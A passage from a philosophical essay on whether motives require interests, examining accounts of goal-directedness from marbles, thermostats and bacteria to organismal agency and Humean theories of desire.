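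A defender could reply that temperature does nothing to bring the bob back, and could require at least two independent *restoring* forces. Blood passes this test, since the kidneys and the muscles both help restore its water content. But a steel bob swinging above a magnet also passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it towards the same resting point, even though adding a magnet to a pendulum does not give it a goal.

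Also requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet do not work together, but it would exclude Nagel's own example of the kidneys and muscles too. Each organ responds to the concentration of water in the blood and neither responds directly to the other, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and magnetism are.

A different approach is to require that what disturbs the system be independent of what restores it. This would exclude a pendulum, whose restoring force matches the disturbing force by physical law. But it would also exclude a working thermostat, since the heating runs more when the room loses more heat. Nagel then revised the condition to disregard any balance that the system itself brings about through its structure.

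His example was the Watt governor, a device with arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and cut the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor from the engine, the arms can be in any position at any engine speed. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer rolls back when pushed. Its return depended on the structure of the bowl, just as the engine's steady speed depended on the governor.

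The last condition Bedau considers is that the causal route from disturbance to correction must not be simple and direct. A guided missile meets this condition, but the ordinary marble does not. To show that complexity is not enough, he describes an increasingly elaborate pendulum. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. He attaches this pendulum to another one, puts both in a chamber without gravity, and powers the magnet with a generator driven by a distant waterfall. He then makes the temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band, depend on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum still has no goal, even though the causal route is now complex and indirect.

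These examples defeat the conditions as stated, but they do not rule out every other condition on a system's workings. The traffic on the bridge plays no part in correcting the pendulum's position. A defender could require that some part of the system register its distance from the goal and be capable of registering it wrongly, as the thermostat's sensor did when it read three degrees too high. The pendulum has no part that could register the bob's position wrongly. Bedau would presumably ask what makes 17°C the wrong temperature for the thermostat to hold. The obvious answer is that the householder wanted 20°C, but this mentions someone whose purposes the device serves. To avoid that, the defender would have to explain error in some other way.

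### Benefit as the missing ingredient

Bedau's own diagnosis is that a marble in a bowl has no goal because its returning to the bottom is of no value to anything. His argument has four premises:

1. The marble persistently and plastically returns to the bottom of the bowl, but it has no goal.
2. Making such a system more complicated does not by itself give it a goal.
3. Behaviour with a goal typically benefits something, whereas the behaviour of things without goals need not benefit anything.
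4. If the marble's behaviour comes to benefit something in a suitable way, the marble and bowl become part of a goal-directed system, although the marble moves exactly as before.

He concludes that value is at least part of what the marble lacked. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true. He claims only that value is necessary for a goal, not that it is sufficient. If a pebble rolls into a hole and happens to keep rain out of an ants' nest, the ants benefit, but the pebble has no goal.

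In support of the third premise, Bedau points out that a woodpecker benefits from hunting for grubs, a mammal from regulating its temperature, and the users of a steam engine from its governor. This pattern has another explanation. Engineers seldom build elaborate devices that are no use to anyone, and natural selection tends to remove animals that spend their energy on useless pursuits. Most goal-seeking would therefore benefit someone or something even if a goal did not, by definition, need a beneficiary.

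The fourth premise is the most interesting because it seems to isolate the effect of value. Bedau imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom, and keeping its balance is good for the creature. He also imagines people who set a marble and bowl on a flat surface and watch the marble to measure the surface's stability. Both the organ and the instrument have functions and belong to systems with goals.

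One could object that the creature and the people add a great deal of complexity, which may be what matters. Bedau answers that a solar system can also contain a simple system that settles into equilibrium, and neither need have a goal. Being part of a complicated system is therefore not enough by itself. But the creature and the people differ from a solar system in more than having interests. They also have goals, which the marble helps them achieve, so the marble may have acquired its role from those goals and not from the benefit.

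To separate these explanations, we have to keep the creature's goal-seeking machinery but remove the benefit. Suppose the creature now lives on soft mud, where falling over is harmless and staying upright brings no benefit. Its muscles still push it upright whenever the marble rolls to one side, and these movements still seem to aim at balance. Bedau could reply that the creature has the organ because balance was good for its ancestors, but then the goal would depend on a past benefit, and nothing would have to benefit now.

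### Goals that benefit nobody

After a homeowner dies, the thermostat goes on heating the empty rooms and still seems to have the goal of keeping them at 20°C. Bedau allows for such cases in a note, where he says that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, because a suitable person may merely have believed or intended that it would be.

This deals with the case of the empty house, but it weakens the argument from goals to interests. If an intention is enough, a goal can exist without a beneficiary, as long as someone intended there to be one. And a person who intends something already has a goal, and very likely a motive, so her intention cannot help explain what goals or motives are.

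The note also doesn't help when nobody intended anything. A dog that smells chocolate in a cupboard may scratch at the door, try to nose it open and come back whenever its owner drags it away. This behaviour is persistent and plastic, and the dog's goal is plainly to get the chocolate, even though the chocolate would poison it. Bedau could say that seeking sweet things is usually good for animals, or once was. That may be true, but it connects value with a general kind of behaviour, and the dog can still have this particular goal when reaching it would do nobody any good.

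Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright in which the goal and the benefit differ in another way. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of the day, and Wright takes their goal to be a roughly constant level of light, because biologists can test this with artificial lights. The light itself doesn't benefit them. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely something such as avoiding predators. In a tank with a movable lamp and no predators, the plankton could pursue the light without becoming any safer. The benefit explains why plankton came to behave this way, but an experimenter identifies their goal by moving the lamp.

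These cases count against the specific version of the interest requirement if interests are benefits and the dog has a motive as well as a goal, because the dog then wants an outcome that is bad for it. They don't affect the general version, since dogs have other interests.

### Goals in marbles and minerals

Bedau's argument would fail at the first step if the marble had a goal. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, thinks it does, though only just. He relies on field theory, which he developed with the biologist Daniel McShea. The theory treats persistence and plasticity as the hallmarks of goal-directedness, but locates their source in a larger structure that surrounds the thing and directs it. For example, when food gives off a chemical that spreads through water, a bacterium can move towards the food from different places and return to its course after something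 knocks it aside. On field theory, the chemical's concentration gradient directs the bacterium. Gravity likewise directs the marble, with the help of the bowl's curved sides.

Babcock suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a thing is more goal-directed the more it can stray from a course and then return to it. A falling rock can hardly stray at all. A marble in a bowl can roll up the side for a few seconds before it rolls back. A bacterium can stray and return much more than a marble can, and human behaviour can do so even more.

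Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, connect this capacity with the possibility of failure. The word *tries* fits a lion chasing a gazelle because the lion often fails. They argue that this freedom exists even if physical laws determine everything that happens. The helium atoms in a drifting balloon must go where the balloon goes, but they can move about within it. This helps explain why the marble is such a marginal case, since it is almost certain to end up at the bottom.

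According to Babcock, McShea thinks so many people deny that the marble has a goal because its behaviour is no longer mysterious. Before Newton, people thought falling stones and rising smoke were seeking their natural places, and Nagel himself allowed that a pendulum might once have counted as goal-directed. Babcock asks what would happen if scientists discovered a law that predicted almost perfectly how microbes look for food. The microbes would seem more mechanical, but they would behave as before, so they would be just as goal-directed.

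The example is a good reply to anyone who says the marble has no goal because its behaviour follows from a simple law. It does not answer Bedau, who says the marble has no goal because its behaviour benefits nothing. The history does not settle the matter either. Newton may have made the goals of stones less mysterious, or people may have learned from physics that stones had never had goals.

In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen objects that McShea makes goal-directedness depend on our judgment, because he ties it to how complex a system seems. Babcock's version largely avoids this objection because a thing's mysteriousness affects only how goal-directed it *looks*, while how far it can stray and return does not depend on anyone's opinion.

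Placing the source of the goal outside the thing raises a more serious worry. If a live bacterium and a dead one lie side by side in the same gradient, only the live one will swim towards the food, so the difference must lie in the bacteria. Field theory can accommodate the influence of both the field and the thing's own workings, but a theory of motives needs to explain what those workings contribute.

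Babcock extends the idea of goals from marbles to minerals. The number of mineral species has grown over the Earth's history, and he argues that this process shows, to some degree, both goals and functions in non-living nature. He relies on field theory for the goals and on a revised version of the selected-effects theory for the functions.

Nguyen describes an older thought experiment of Bedau's that supports the opposite conclusion. Crystals in a lifeless world undergo natural selection, but nothing in that world happens for the sake of anything else, so nothing has a function. Nguyen finds this a powerful counterexample to the view that selection is enough for a function. Babcock can reply that it merely assumes that lifeless things have no functions, which he denies. Even if Bedau is right about the crystals, the example affects only the claim about functions, because field theory doesn't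 explain goals by selection.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because both sides begin from judgements about cases. Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel assumed they knew which processes have goals, apart from a few problem cases, and he doubts that they were entitled to assume this. If the word "goal" has no sharp objective boundary, the marble example can't settle the disagreement. If marbles and minerals do have goals, then having a goal requires very little, and nobody would infer that a marble acts for a reason. A defender of the interest requirement would lose Bedau's argument, but she could still hold that motives require interests even though goals do not.

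### The engine's user and the governor

Even if Bedau is right that every goal needs a beneficiary, it doesn't follow that whatever has the goal must benefit. The governor keeps an engine running at a steady speed, and Bedau counts this as goal-directed because it benefits the people who use the engine. The governor itself has no interest in the engine's speed, or in anything else. To get from Bedau's principle to the interest requirement, that a thing with a motive must itself have interests, a defender needs the further premise that the beneficiary and the goal-seeker are the same. The governor is a counterexample to that premise.

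She might limit the premise to goals that nobody has conferred on the system. That would exclude the governor, because engineers gave it its goal. But nobody gave the kidneys their goal of helping to keep the water content of the blood at about 90%, which is good for the mammal and not, or not primarily, for the kidneys. She could answer that the kidneys are part of the mammal and that the goal really belongs to the whole animal. That is plausible, but she would then need to explain which systems count as wholes and why goals belong to them.

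When a woman opens a window for a stranger, her action can have a goal under Bedau's principle because the stranger will be more comfortable. The stranger's interest meets the condition, so the principle gives no reason to think that she must have interests of her own. She does have them, but Bedau's argument does not explain why they should affect whether she has a motive.

Bedau stresses that the marble in his example moves in the same way when it becomes an organ or an instrument. Gravity and the shape of the bowl fully explain its movement in each case. The benefit may affect whether we should call the movement goal-directed, but it does not affect what makes the marble move. To show that interests turn a cause into a motive, a defender needs a case in which the system itself benefits and the benefit helps to explain how it keeps behaving as it does. The bacterium is a better candidate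 than the governor, because it would soon be unable to swim without the sugar it swims towards.

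## Organisms that must act to survive

In the early 1950s, Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that Wiener and others had founded in the 1940s. Jonas thought that cybernetics had left out need, though some of its advocates believed that it explained purpose. He built his critique on the kind of difference that separates a pike, which dies if it doesn't eat, from a torpedo, which is still a torpedo after ten years in a warehouse.

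### The torpedo and its pilot

Sachs's *Naturalized Teleology* reconstructs Jonas's argument. A human pilot steers a torpedo towards a ship, using it as an instrument for her own purpose. An engineer then replaces her with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder. Jonas sees no reason to credit the regulator with a purpose, since it is just another part, and he thinks it would be odd if the pilot's purpose passed to the torpedo as a whole. He concludes that the torpedo carries out a purpose but has none of its own.

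This doesn't yet distinguish animals from torpedoes. A pike has the purpose of catching a minnow although none of its nerve cells does, and someone could say the same of a torpedo and its parts. Jonas answers that the pike needs the minnow. He describes organisms as having a "needful freedom", because they are partly independent of their surroundings but depend on them to stay alive. A torpedo doesn't need to hit anything to keep existing, and hitting its target destroys it.

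Jonas doubted that science could capture this need. He imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else. The observer could account for every particle that passed through a living body, but would see only a temporary gathering of particles, not a single thing that keeps itself going. Jonas thought that we recognise organisms for what they are because we are alive ourselves. Sachs reports that two critics, Villalobos and Ward, call this anthropomorphism because it extends what human beings know about themselves to everything that lives. The complaint seems fair, since a person can't infer from her own feeling of hunger whether an oak has a stake in anything.

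Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the contrast between purposes that come from outside a thing and those that come from within it. He argues that cybernetics and evolutionary biology cast doubt on this contrast by modelling purpose on artefacts. Sachs wants to keep the contrast without relying on Jonas's appeal to experience. He agrees with Jonas that feedback is not enough to give a thing its own purpose, but he thinks another kind of causal circle is enough.

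### How a cell makes itself

The feedback loop in a living cell produces the cell's own parts. The cell's chemical reactions make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of self-production "autopoiesis". A thermostat also works by a feedback loop, but the heating it controls does nothing to build or repair its switch.

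Sachs relies on a later version, the organisational approach of Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others. Its main idea is the constraint, a cause that limits how a process can go. A membrane limits where molecules can move, for example, and an enzyme favours some reactions over others. A system has "closure of constraints" if each constraint depends on others in the system and helps to sustain others. The system must also be open to a flow of energy and matter, because it needs both to rebuild its structures as they wear out.

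According to Sachs, closure and openness together explain needful freedom. The cell is free to the extent that closure protects it from outside changes, and needy because it must keep finding fuel. Jonas's physicist could therefore identify an organism by working out which structures keep which others in existence.

This approach has two advantages as an account of interests. It avoids the circularity in Feinberg's account because it doesn't mention desires. It also doesn't depend on ancestry. Sachs argues that purposes cannot come from natural selection, because selection requires organisms that are already organised in this way. A cactus produced by a freak accident would need water from the start, whether or not its spines had a function.

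Sachs's reply to Jonas deals only with need, but Jonas said that cybernetics also had no concept of concern or interest. Closure explains why a cell falls apart without certain things. This may give the cell a good of its own, but it doesn't follow that falling apart matters from the cell's point of view. Jonas based that further claim on experience, which Sachs wants to keep out of the science.

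### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), try to get from self-production to agency. They complain that most definitions of an agent use words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They start by roughly describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment, and they draw three conditions from this description.

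The system must have *individuality*, which means it must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on forever.

*Interactional asymmetry.* The system must sometimes control how it and its surroundings affect each other. It needn't supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do the work. Nor is it enough to measure how strongly each side influences the other, because a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in much the same way for almost the whole drop. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations, which in simplified form are:

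d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *p* stands for some of the conditions that govern how they interact, such as whether the diver has ground under her feet. In the first two equations, agent and environment affect each other symmetrically. In the third, a change in the agent changes the conditions. When the diver jumps, her muscles change the conditions, and gravity then produces the rest of the dive. The third equation has to hold only for a limited time.

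Normativity requires that the system be able to succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor is not her action, because it doesn't respond to any norm that she generates.

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

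| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An organism can benefit from something it doesn't do itself. Warmth, for example, is good for a kitten by a standard that the kitten's own body sets, but its mother provides the warmth.

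Their full definition replaces the conditions with a description of a system that would meet them. A system is an agent, in a particular interaction with its environment, if and only if:

1. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others, enables at least one of the others, and would tend to run down if isolated from them. The network also depends on conditions in its environment.
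2. It changes the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes that make it up.

Di Paolo calls the tendency to run down "precariousness." Unlike a stone, which persists if nothing disturbs it, an organism persists only if it keeps doing something. The standard also comes from this need, because some things an organism might do would keep the network going and others would not. The definition doesn't require life, since patterns of brain activity or social habits might also sustain one another.

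Taken literally, the second clause leaves no room for failure. If a bird flies to an empty feeder, the flight does nothing to maintain the bird, so the bird would not be an agent in making it. But the normativity condition requires that agents be able to fail. A natural repair is to say that such flights *usually* help to maintain the bird. This makes failure possible again, but the standard now concerns a general pattern of behaviour, and the bird's motive for this particular flight still needs explaining.

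### A bacterium in a gradient

The common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by turning several long filaments, each driven by a rotary motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a run that lasts about a second. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction.

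The cell is too small to navigate by comparing sugar concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with the recent past. Receptors on its surface bind the sugar, and a slower chemical adjustment of the receptors acts as a memory lasting a few seconds. If the concentration is rising, the motors become less likely to reverse, so the run lasts longer.

A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose the cell swims at 20 micrometres a second and is equally likely to point up or down the gradient after each tumble. Runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds on average and runs down it last one second, so they cover 30 and 20 micrometres. One run in each direction takes 2.7 seconds, including 0.2 seconds for two tumbles, and leaves the cell 10 micrometres further up. The cell therefore climbs about 220 micrometres a minute, roughly a hundred times its own length, without ever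 choosing a direction. Barandiaran and colleagues note that, from the bacterium's point of view, there is no space, only an intensity that rises and falls as its motors turn.

The bacterium makes and repairs its own membrane, so it is an individual. It changes how it interacts with the gradient by reversing its motors, and it needs what it swims towards. It therefore seems to meet all three conditions.

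But swimming is less closely tied to need than the table suggests. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can. It swims up a gradient of one unusable chemical, a close relative of the sugar galactose, because the molecules bind to its receptors, just as galactose does. On the literal definition, the cell would be an agent in the galactose gradient but not in the other, although it uses the same machinery in both. Barandiaran and colleagues specify in their table that the bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism, which is not true of all bacterial swimming.

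### The first reasons and the simplest agents

Daniel Dennett argues in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that at first there were causes but no reasons, because nothing had interests. Then simple replicators appeared. They knew nothing of their interests and perhaps, strictly speaking, had none, but Dennett thinks we can look back and assign them interests in a way that isn't arbitrary, because some conditions favour their continued replication and others threaten it. Once something acts to preserve itself, he adds, the boundary between it and the rest of the world begins to matter.

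Dennett's claim that interests and reasons arrive together does not establish the interest requirement, because "reason" has a different sense in each. The reasons Dennett has in mind can exist without anyone recognising them. There was a reason for an early cell to keep poison out, because poison would destroy it, and a biologist can cite this reason billions of years later. It is something like a normative reason, and together with selection it may help to explain why cells have membranes. But the cell did not act in light of it, as the interest requirement's sense of "reason" demands.

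In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), Tyler Burge argues that agency is much older than reasons, beliefs or even perception. On his account, a paramecium, a single-celled creature covered in tiny hairs, acts when it swims by beating them. Burge counts behaviour as action when it is functional, coordinated and due to the whole organism rather than to a subsystem alone. Eating meets the last condition because the whole animal does it, whereas digestion happens through the workings of the gut.

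Burge's norms are standards for how well an organism performs functions such as feeding, moving about or mating. The organism needn't be aware of them. His account therefore supports a wide view of agency without requiring concern, felt or unfelt. It also leaves open whether the standards are always about the organism's own good, since mating can be risky for the animal.

### Flames, storms and a robot that recharges

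A candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick and feeds the flame. A hurricane draws up warm, moist air, leaving low pressure below that draws in more. Like the bathtub vortex, neither seems to have interests, but each helps keep itself going.

Sachs calls such systems self-organising but not self-determining. The flame did not make the wick, whereas a cell maintains some of the conditions it depends on by repairing its membrane, finding food and getting rid of waste. This looks like a difference of degree, since a wildfire dries out the vegetation ahead of it, and a large one can create its own wind, while a bacterium doesn't make the sugar it finds. Sachs concedes in a note that it isn't entirely clear how adding further constraints explains the difference.

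Mossio and Bich (2017) try to distinguish organisms more sharply from flames, hurricanes and the water cycle. They argue that these involve cycles at a single level of causation, while organisms achieve closure, which requires two levels. Babcock objects that Mossio and Bich give no example of the two levels, so it is hard to see how closure works. A cell may be an example. Fuel and materials flow through it at one level, and at the other, the membrane and enzymes that channel the flow maintain one another.

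Babcock's other criticism is harder to answer. Mossio and Bich leave open whether some lifeless systems help to maintain themselves, and accept that any such systems would have purposes, though of a radically different kind from those of organisms. Babcock accepts this result because he thinks a hurricane is slightly goal-directed anyway. It is a problem for someone who wants self-maintenance to explain interests, because the hurricane would then have a small interest in warm water. Babcock also reports the philosopher Justin Garson's objection that a panic disorder helps to keep itself going, so an organisational account of functions implies that the disorder is functional, although it is bad for the person who has it.

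The second clause of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition handles the hurricane better. A hurricane weakens over cool water but cannot detect this and change course, whereas a bacterium is more likely to tumble and set off in a new direction when its surroundings get worse. But this clause excludes the hurricane because it lacks regulation, not because it lacks needs, and interests were supposed to explain the exclusion.

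A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low regulates its energy supply. Jonas would say that it doesn't need electricity as a pike needs food, because a flat battery doesn't destroy it and its owner can charge it a year later. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also doubt that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own. They point out that organisms must constantly counteract decay, partly by making their own chemical components, and attribute a machine's apparent agency to the people who made it.

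The better argument for distinguishing the robot from an organism is that the robot doesn't produce the parts on which it depends. This argument applies to present robots but not to every possible machine, because Barandiaran and colleagues' definition would include a machine whose processes sustained one another. The ability to stop and start again can't be the difference, since some bacteria form spores that stay dormant for years. Giving the robot a memory that disappears when the power fails wouldn't help much either. It would then have to recharge to remain the robot it was, but it is hard to believe that changing the type of memory chip gives it a stake in anything.

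### Acting against one's own survival

In many species of octopus, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies at about the time they hatch. She cleans the eggs and drives off intruders, so her behaviour is flexible and plainly directed at something, but it doesn't help maintain her. If we say that it maintains her lineage, the beneficiary is no longer the octopus, and the argument that an agent must act because *it* will otherwise cease to exist no longer applies.

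Barandiaran and colleagues have another option, because they allow norms that belong to psychological or cultural forms of life as well as to metabolism. A hunger striker may damage her body in order to remain the person she takes herself to be, someone loyal to a cause. This describes some hunger strikes well, but it does not cover every suicide, because a person who takes her own life ends her psychological and social existence as well as her biological one. She may be acting on an interest, such as ending her pain, but that is not an interest in continuing to exist.

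Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, makes a related objection with less dramatic cases. An animal may aim to eat a particular insect, but it won't die if the insect gets away. Fulda adds that organisms can malfunction and still survive, so failing to reach a goal is not the same as ceasing to exist. Barandiaran and colleagues can partly answer this, since they say that norms allow for degrees of success and that an imbalance can prompt an organism to act before its existence is in danger. That answer covers the animal that misses an insect, but not the octopus, because she dies even if everything she does succeeds.

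These cases refute the idea that every motive serves the agent's survival. If survival needs are the only interests, the cases also refute the specific version of the interest requirement, but not the general version. An octopus that guards her eggs has needs like any other animal, and had to meet them for long enough to lay the eggs. But if those needs do not explain why she guards the eggs, having needs may only be correlated with having the motive.

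### Whether organismal agency explains anything

Some biologists and philosophers now argue that biology should treat all organisms as agents, including those without nervous systems. The philosopher James DiFrisco and his co-author Gawne reject this view in *Biological agency*. They examine the claim that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain organisms' capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity, and conclude that it is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, accepts that such a bold claim would need strong proof, but objects that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen a broad target.

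The argument was still going on in July 2026, when Quanta Magazine (2026) reported DiFrisco's view that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used to talk about human behaviour. He thinks applying it to all of biology risks suggesting that all life has a hidden self-awareness. The magazine also reported the complaint that calling organisms agents merely redescribes what science has always known, since even the most gene-centred biologists accept that many organisms adapt their behaviour to circumstances.

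A mechanistic explanation of why a bacterium swam up a glucose gradient describes the receptors and motors that produced this path. Fulda argues that it leaves out the fact that the organism would have drawn a different response from its repertoire if the circumstances or the goal had been different. The single-celled *Stentor roeseli*, for example, switches between several ways of avoiding an irritant in an order that isn't random. Fulda compares goals with viscosity, which lets physicists describe how both honey and milk flow without following their different molecules one by one.

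The comparison is helpful, but it supports only a modest conclusion. If biologists knew the whole mechanism, including the parts that would have operated in other circumstances, they could work out what the organism would have done without citing its goal. Citing the goal would still save them a great deal of work and reveal similarities between creatures that are built differently. The pattern also has limits, since a bacterium in a gradient of Adler's useless chemical doesn't switch to whatever would feed it.

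*What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?* separates the question of whether purposes improve biological explanations from how they would affect our conception of nature and of ourselves. The interest requirement belongs mainly with the second, philosophical question. A bacterium might have a good of its own even if biologists could do without the word "agency", and it would not follow that it has motives if they found the word indispensable.

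### A motive or a standard of success

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, describe the possibility of success or failure as characteristic of intentional behaviour. They are right, but a heart can also fail, and nobody thinks a heart has motives. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that we need the concepts of norms, intentions and reasons to describe purposive systems, from the simplest cell-like structures to human beings. For the simplest of these systems, survival needs seem to provide only the norms.

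Fulda compares two theories of goals. The organisational approach treats a goal as an effect of what the system does that helps to cause what it does next. Fulda objects that this explains how the behaviour comes about but not why the goal requires it. The rival ecological approach, which he associates with the philosopher Denis Walsh, starts from what the goal requires in the circumstances but does not explain the physical causes. Fulda wants to combine them. A motive would need something from each, because it has to cause behaviour and also direct the agent towards an outcome.

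In Adler's bacteria, the need that makes a movement a mistake is separate from what causes the movement. The bacteria need food, so swimming towards a chemical they cannot use is a mistake, but they still do it when the chemical's molecules bind to their receptors. Need and movement are more closely connected in bacteria that steer partly by how well their own energy supply is working. When the supply falls, they change direction more often, so the state of need itself, or at least a sign of it, affects what they do.

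A self-producing individual can be the source of a movement that meets a vital need and still have no motive for it. While a woman is asleep, carbon dioxide builds up in her blood, her brainstem detects the change, and she breathes more deeply. She would die without breathing, but she has no motive for it. When she later dives into a lake and swims back up for air, she does have a motive, although her need for oxygen and her interest in staying alive are the same as when she was asleep.

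Burge could say that the whole woman swims, whereas only a subsystem controls her breathing while she sleeps. Barandiaran and colleagues could say something similar, because they hold that regulation by a separate controller inside the agent is not genuine. Either answer may be right, but both locate the difference in how her behaviour is organised rather than in her need for air, which is the same in both cases. The more obvious difference is that she wants air when she is in the lake and not when she is asleep.

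## Desire, caring and what makes a cause a motive

The swimmer wants air and the sleeper doesn't, although both need it. Perhaps wanting is what distinguishes a motive from other causes. If so, whether motives require interests depends on what wanting is. If something can have a desire without caring about anything, a thing without interests could have motives. If desiring something involves caring about it, the interest requirement gains support that facts about survival did not give it.

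### The Humean theory and direction of fit

David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On his view, a man who believes there is a café round the corner won't go there unless he wants something, such as coffee or company. The Humean theory of motivation says that motivation always requires a desire. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a strong version, on which action requires only a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and reasoning can give someone a new desire only if it starts from a desire she already has. Opponents reply that judging something to be good, or one's duty, can be enough to move a person.

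Humeans usually distinguish desires from beliefs by their "direction of fit", an idea that goes back to Anscombe. She imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the shopping list, because the world is supposed to match it, while a belief is like the detective's record, which is supposed to match what happens.

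The philosopher Michael Smith replaced the metaphor with a description of what the two states do. A belief that the window is open tends to disappear when its owner has a perception of the window as shut. A desire that the window be open tends to survive that perception and disposes her to open it. Smith then argues for the Humean theory as follows:

1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
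2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.

It follows that having a motivating reason involves having a desire. The argument isn't about anyone's good, but it suggests that a motive differs from a push because it involves a desire that can be satisfied. If a woman walks to the door because she wants to leave, reaching it satisfies her desire, whereas a gust of wind that blows her there has no desire to satisfy.

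A desire must also lead to the right means. Thomas Nagel thought it mysterious that thirst should make someone put a coin in a slot. She also needs beliefs about money and vending machines, but Nagel wanted to know how these combine with thirst to produce the action. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, answers that part of desiring something is being moved towards what one believes to be the means to it. His opponents object that we can imagine a being who knows that the coin would get her a drink and isn't moved to use it, or whose thirst moves her to do things she believes will keep her thirsty. On Finlay's account, such a being would not really desire a drink.

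The example is also awkward for the view that interests turn causes into motives. The strange being could need water as badly as anyone else. She lacks a suitable connection between her thirst, her beliefs and her movements, and a greater need for water would not supply it.

### Whether a thermostat's setting is a desire

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C in a room at 18°C. Its sensor reading changes whenever the temperature changes, as a belief should. Its setting stays at 20°C despite the reading and disposes the device to warm the room. If the reading counts as a perception, the setting fits Smith's description of a desire. Smith could deny that a thermostat perceives anything, but he would then need an account of perception that excludes the sensor.

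A Humean can instead require more of a desire than one fixed response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a simple theory on which desiring an outcome is being disposed to act so as to bring it about. That implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. A better version says that someone who desires an outcome is disposed to take whatever actions she *believes* are likely to bring it about. The thermostat can turn on the heating but can't believe that shutting the window would help, so this version excludes it because it lacks beliefs, not because it has no stake in the temperature.

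Even the better version counts some states as desires that are not. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and who is so nervous about it that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Some philosophers therefore add that a desire must have the function of bringing about its object, a function that a nervous belief lacks. But a thermostat's setting has such a function, because its designers gave it one, so this condition cannot replace the condition about beliefs.

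In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue that Smith's description also fails for people. A driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because she knows the appearance is misleading. Her belief survives a contrary perception, which on Smith's description only a desire should do. Smith could say that a belief disappears when the person comes to *believe* the opposite, but he would then be using the notion of belief to explain what a belief is.

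Sobel and Copp give the example of Sue, who supports the San Francisco 49ers until they begin to lose. She really does want them to win, but her desire behaves like a belief because it disappears as soon as the world stops matching it. They argue that defining desires instead as states the world *ought* to match, whatever actually happens, presupposes the difference between a belief's being true and a desire's being satisfied, which direction of fit was meant to explain.

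The Humean theory leaves out interests, but that causes none of these problems. While her enthusiasm lasts, Sue has as much of a stake in football as most fans do. A Humean could avoid the counterexamples by using "desire" for anything that gets someone to act, but then, according to a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, it would be no surprise to find a desire behind every action. The specific version of the interest requirement is just as empty if "it mattered to her" means only "it moved her".

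### How the object appears to the agent

Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, distinguished motivation from causation by asking how an object affects someone. He held that an object motivates a person through the properties she experiences it as having, not through physical properties she may know nothing about. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who developed Husserl's ideas, wrote that a motive acts only through its significance.

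Suppose the sweating stranger is the landlord of the woman at the window. She detests him but has dealt with him only by letter, so she doesn't recognize him. We can truly say that the stranger's discomfort moved her to open the window. If we replace "the stranger's discomfort" with "her landlord's discomfort", the claim becomes false, or at least false as an account of her motive, because she would have let her landlord swelter. Claims about mere causation stay true when we swap one description of a thing for another. If a falling branch broke a window, and that branch was the oldest on the tree, then the oldest branch on the tree broke the window.

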